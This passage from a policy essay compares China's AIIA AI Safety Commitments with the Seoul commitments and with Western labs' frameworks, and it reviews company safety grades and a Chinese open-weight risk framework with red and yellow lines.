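Far more Chinese companies signed a domestic document, the AI Safety Commitments, which the AIIA launched on 24 December 2024 with 17 signatories. They include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, and older AI companies such as iFlytek and SenseTime. One English translation mistakenly calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest". Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not on the list, although it was about to release a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1.

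The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six pledges. Companies promise to:

1. Appoint a leader for AI safety and security, set up a specialised team and define "realistic" risk baselines.
2. Red-team models, meaning attack them to find weaknesses, before releasing or updating them.
3. Protect training data from poisoning, and protect business secrets and users' data.
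4. Monitor their software and hardware, run penetration tests and prepare for incidents.
5. Disclose their safety measures and their models' abilities, limits and risks.
6. Research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI.

Two of the six commitments are about data and infrastructure, which fits the broad meaning of *anquan*. The testing pledge is also broad. For large models, companies should prioritize testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A hospital could use such tests to check whether a model gives reliable medical advice, but not whether the model could help somebody break into the hospital's network.

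CAICT soon asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledges, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their risk assessment methods, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contain the two companies' rules for handling dangerous capabilities. So CAICT knew about the threshold approach and thought Chinese companies could learn from it.

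Ng's October 2024 talk came two months before the commitments. Concordia AI later called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. It found that they overlap with the Seoul commitments on transparency and basic safety research, but that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining risk thresholds. Singer reached much the same conclusion and noticed that some of the wording is identical. He suggested red lines might have looked like overregulation at a time when the government wanted AI to lift the economy. Getting 17 signatures may also have been easier without them.

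### What if a test finds a dangerous model?

The table compares the two collective texts with Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described them in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Named leader and specialised team | Clear roles and resources | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, which leaders can override |
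| Red-teaming | Before each release or update | By insiders and outsiders, for severe threats | Strong tests for autonomous research and scheming | Broadest range of tests |
| Transparency | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks | Same, plus a safety framework | Published framework and risk reports | Published framework |
| Outside oversight | "All stakeholders", with no mechanism | Explain what role outsiders have, if any | Outside reviews of compliance and risk reports | Outside testing, some of it after wide internal use |
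| Risk thresholds | Baselines of the company's choice | Required for severe risks | Yes, mostly qualitative | Yes, but hard to measure |
| Duty to stop | None | Yes, if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough | Will consider a pause, depending on competitors | Can adjust requirements in light of competitors |
| Enforcement | None, but CAICT collects reports | None | Internal, plus some US state and EU law | Internal, plus some US state and EU law |

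Suppose a developer finds that its new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. Under the Chinese commitments, it should follow its own process for reducing the risk and inform the public. If it wants to publish the weights, it should also take "appropriate safety measures". It could then release the model without clearly breaking any of the six pledges. It might also never have tested for this ability, because cyberattacks are not among the priorities for testing.

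A company that signed the Seoul commitments should have set a threshold beforehand for how much of this capability is too much. It has promised not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds the threshold if safeguards can't bring the risk back down. But each company chooses its own threshold, so it could set one high enough that it never has to stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI have more detailed procedures than the Seoul text requires, but they have weakened their promises to stop. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if necessary. Version 3.0 of its policy commits it only to considering a pause, based partly on what competitors do. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On the duty to stop, the Chinese commitments are therefore closer to Western practice than to the Seoul text.

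Something close to the cyberattack example happened in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. Anthropic chose to hold it back, judging it too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department, which has export-control powers, ordered its suspension on national security grounds.

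Z.AI faced a similar choice that summer with its GLM-5.3 model. Citing dual-use risks, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which Z.AI staff co-wrote, and it relies on a company statement. Still, it suggests that a Chinese developer can be cautious without a published framework requiring it. Outsiders can't tell which test result, if any, would have made Z.AI withhold the weights.

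Neither set of joint commitments carries penalties, but the Chinese one has a more plausible route to becoming law. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and Singer points out that an AIIA self-discipline pledge from 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. However, 10 of the 17 signatories contributed to the national standard on generative AI safety, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), and that standard has no test for weapons or loss of control. Those companies did not use the opportunity to make their voluntary promises on frontier risks binding.

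### Have the companies kept their promises?

AI Safety in China's review of 2024 called the implementation of companies' commitments a critical question for 2025 and noted that the Chinese text set no timetable. The first evidence came in July 2025, when 18 companies disclosed what they were doing, by CAICT's count. CAICT and the AIIA published brief summaries of 43 common practices on a website. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that month's World AI Conference, found the summaries "relatively generic" and without much detail about individual companies. They are therefore weak evidence of compliance. For example, a statement that companies commonly red-team their models doesn't show that DeepSeek tested whether its latest model could help with bioweapons.

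CAICT's January 2026 report gives a better idea of the gap. It advises companies to set red lines and decide how much frontier risk they will accept. Its example for red lines is Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, but its example for frontier risk is OpenAI. CAICT had been collecting Chinese companies' practices for months, so it would probably have used a good Chinese example if it had known of one. The choice of OpenAI also fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai, that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance.

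In July 2025, CAICT and several research institutions released an updated version of the commitments through the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The first five pledges stayed the same, and a new seventh pledge covers international cooperation. The sixth now calls on companies to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk scenarios, which brings it closer to the cyberattack example, though it doesn't define those scenarios. But the drafters removed the reference to agents, embodied AI and "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the original came to addressing loss of control.

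By then five more companies had signed the original commitments, bringing the total to 22. The newcomers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, so the longer list is weak evidence about frontier safety.

Singer had become more sceptical by October 2025. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), he and two colleagues described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments and said that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. A reader called the article highly misleading, replying that the second round was only a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the first round.

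CAICT's announcement, which Secrss (2025) reposted with the full text in both languages, supports neither side completely. The document has seven pledges in the same form as the original six, and its preamble calls them a code of conduct, so it is not a work plan. But it names no company as a signatory. The members of the network launched it, and CAICT presented it together with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. CAICT said it would next work with signatory companies on disclosure and testing to put the text into practice. DeepSeek's absence from the text therefore means very little, because Alibaba and Tencent are absent too. DeepSeek had signed the original in December 2024. It may also have been one of the 18 companies that disclosed their practices, but CAICT doesn't list them, so this part of the reader's reply remains unconfirmed.

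The claim about Seoul is better supported, at least for Z.AI. In July 2026, well over a year after the Paris deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no published safety framework at Z.AI. It found none at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek either, but most of the 17 companies in the AIIA's first group never signed the Seoul commitments, so they can't have broken them.

Western signatories have a better but imperfect record. An earlier check by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the Western developers it tracked had published frameworks, but it was unclear how much two of them had put into practice. The French company Mistral signed the commitments at Seoul but has no framework.

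### How the companies scored in 2026

The Future of Life Institute assessed nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts each graded the areas that matched their expertise, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
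|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.AI | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The three leaders are all American, but an American and a European company failed along with DeepSeek, so "Western labs" is too broad a category for a fair comparison. (The institute's own text also gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its score of 2.28 matches the C in the table.)

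The Chinese companies' grades varied by area. Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. One would expect this pattern from companies whose regulator tests for content and discrimination but not for weapons. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the regulatory environment, and described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

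The grades warrant caution. The index relies mainly on public information, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.AI answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute could not verify what companies told it.

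Some indicators also suit Western companies better. Companies earn credit for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, and for reporting to the G7, which China does not belong to. They earn none for signing the AIIA commitments. To reduce this bias, the institute briefed reviewers on Chinese regulation, and one of the seven was Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Different indicators might raise the Chinese companies' grades for information sharing, but they would not raise an F in risk assessment to a pass, because that grade depends on evidence of testing.

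### A Chinese framework with thresholds

China has frameworks with risk thresholds, and Concordia helped write them. In July 2025 Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they updated a year later. It sets red lines, which are outcomes a developer must not accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. The lines cover risks including cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Concordia and the laboratory also tested 18 leading models for signs of crossing them. AI Frontiers called this a significant step towards the kind of risk evaluation done in the United States and Britain, but considered Chinese work still far less mature.

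Z.AI and Concordia followed in November 2026 with the framework for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues adopt the existing red and yellow lines, but argue that open-weight models should count as crossing them at a lower level of capability. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen users, block requests and withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once the weights are public. Others can also retrain the model, so developers should test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make, not just the version they intend to release.

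To decide whether a model has crossed a line, developers weigh four factors: where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. The framework has no formula for combining them. Exact numbers might suggest more precision than is possible at this stage, but without them a company that wants to release a model could easily weigh the factors in a way that justifies the release. The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone the developer can publish the weights, in the yellow zone it should restrict or stage the release, and in the red zone it should suspend or postpone the release and re-evaluate the model.

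In the cyberattack example, a model over the red line would therefore stay unpublished, which the AIIA commitments do not require. The authors give less attention to loss of control. They leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does, although the red lines they adopt cover it. This reasoning is debatable because a developer can shut down a misbehaving model on its own servers but can't recall one that thousands of other people are running, a point the authors make about misuse.

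The framework makes recommendations to developers in general and does not bind Z.AI. No clause commits the company to sorting its next model into a zone or to accepting the result. Z.AI promised at Seoul to publish its own thresholds and procedures, and the framework does not fulfil that promise. Z.AI could come much closer to fulfilling it with a short statement adopting the framework for its own releases.

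Concordia is a co-author here as well as an analyst. Tse is the first of the eight listed contributors, five from Concordia and three from Z.AI, and Ng is among those thanked for feedback. If Concordia later reports that Chinese companies are moving towards risk thresholds, it will partly be assessing its own work, which adds to the interests it already discloses. One test that doesn't depend on Concordia's judgement is whether Z.AI publishes the zone for its next major open-weight model and the results behind it.
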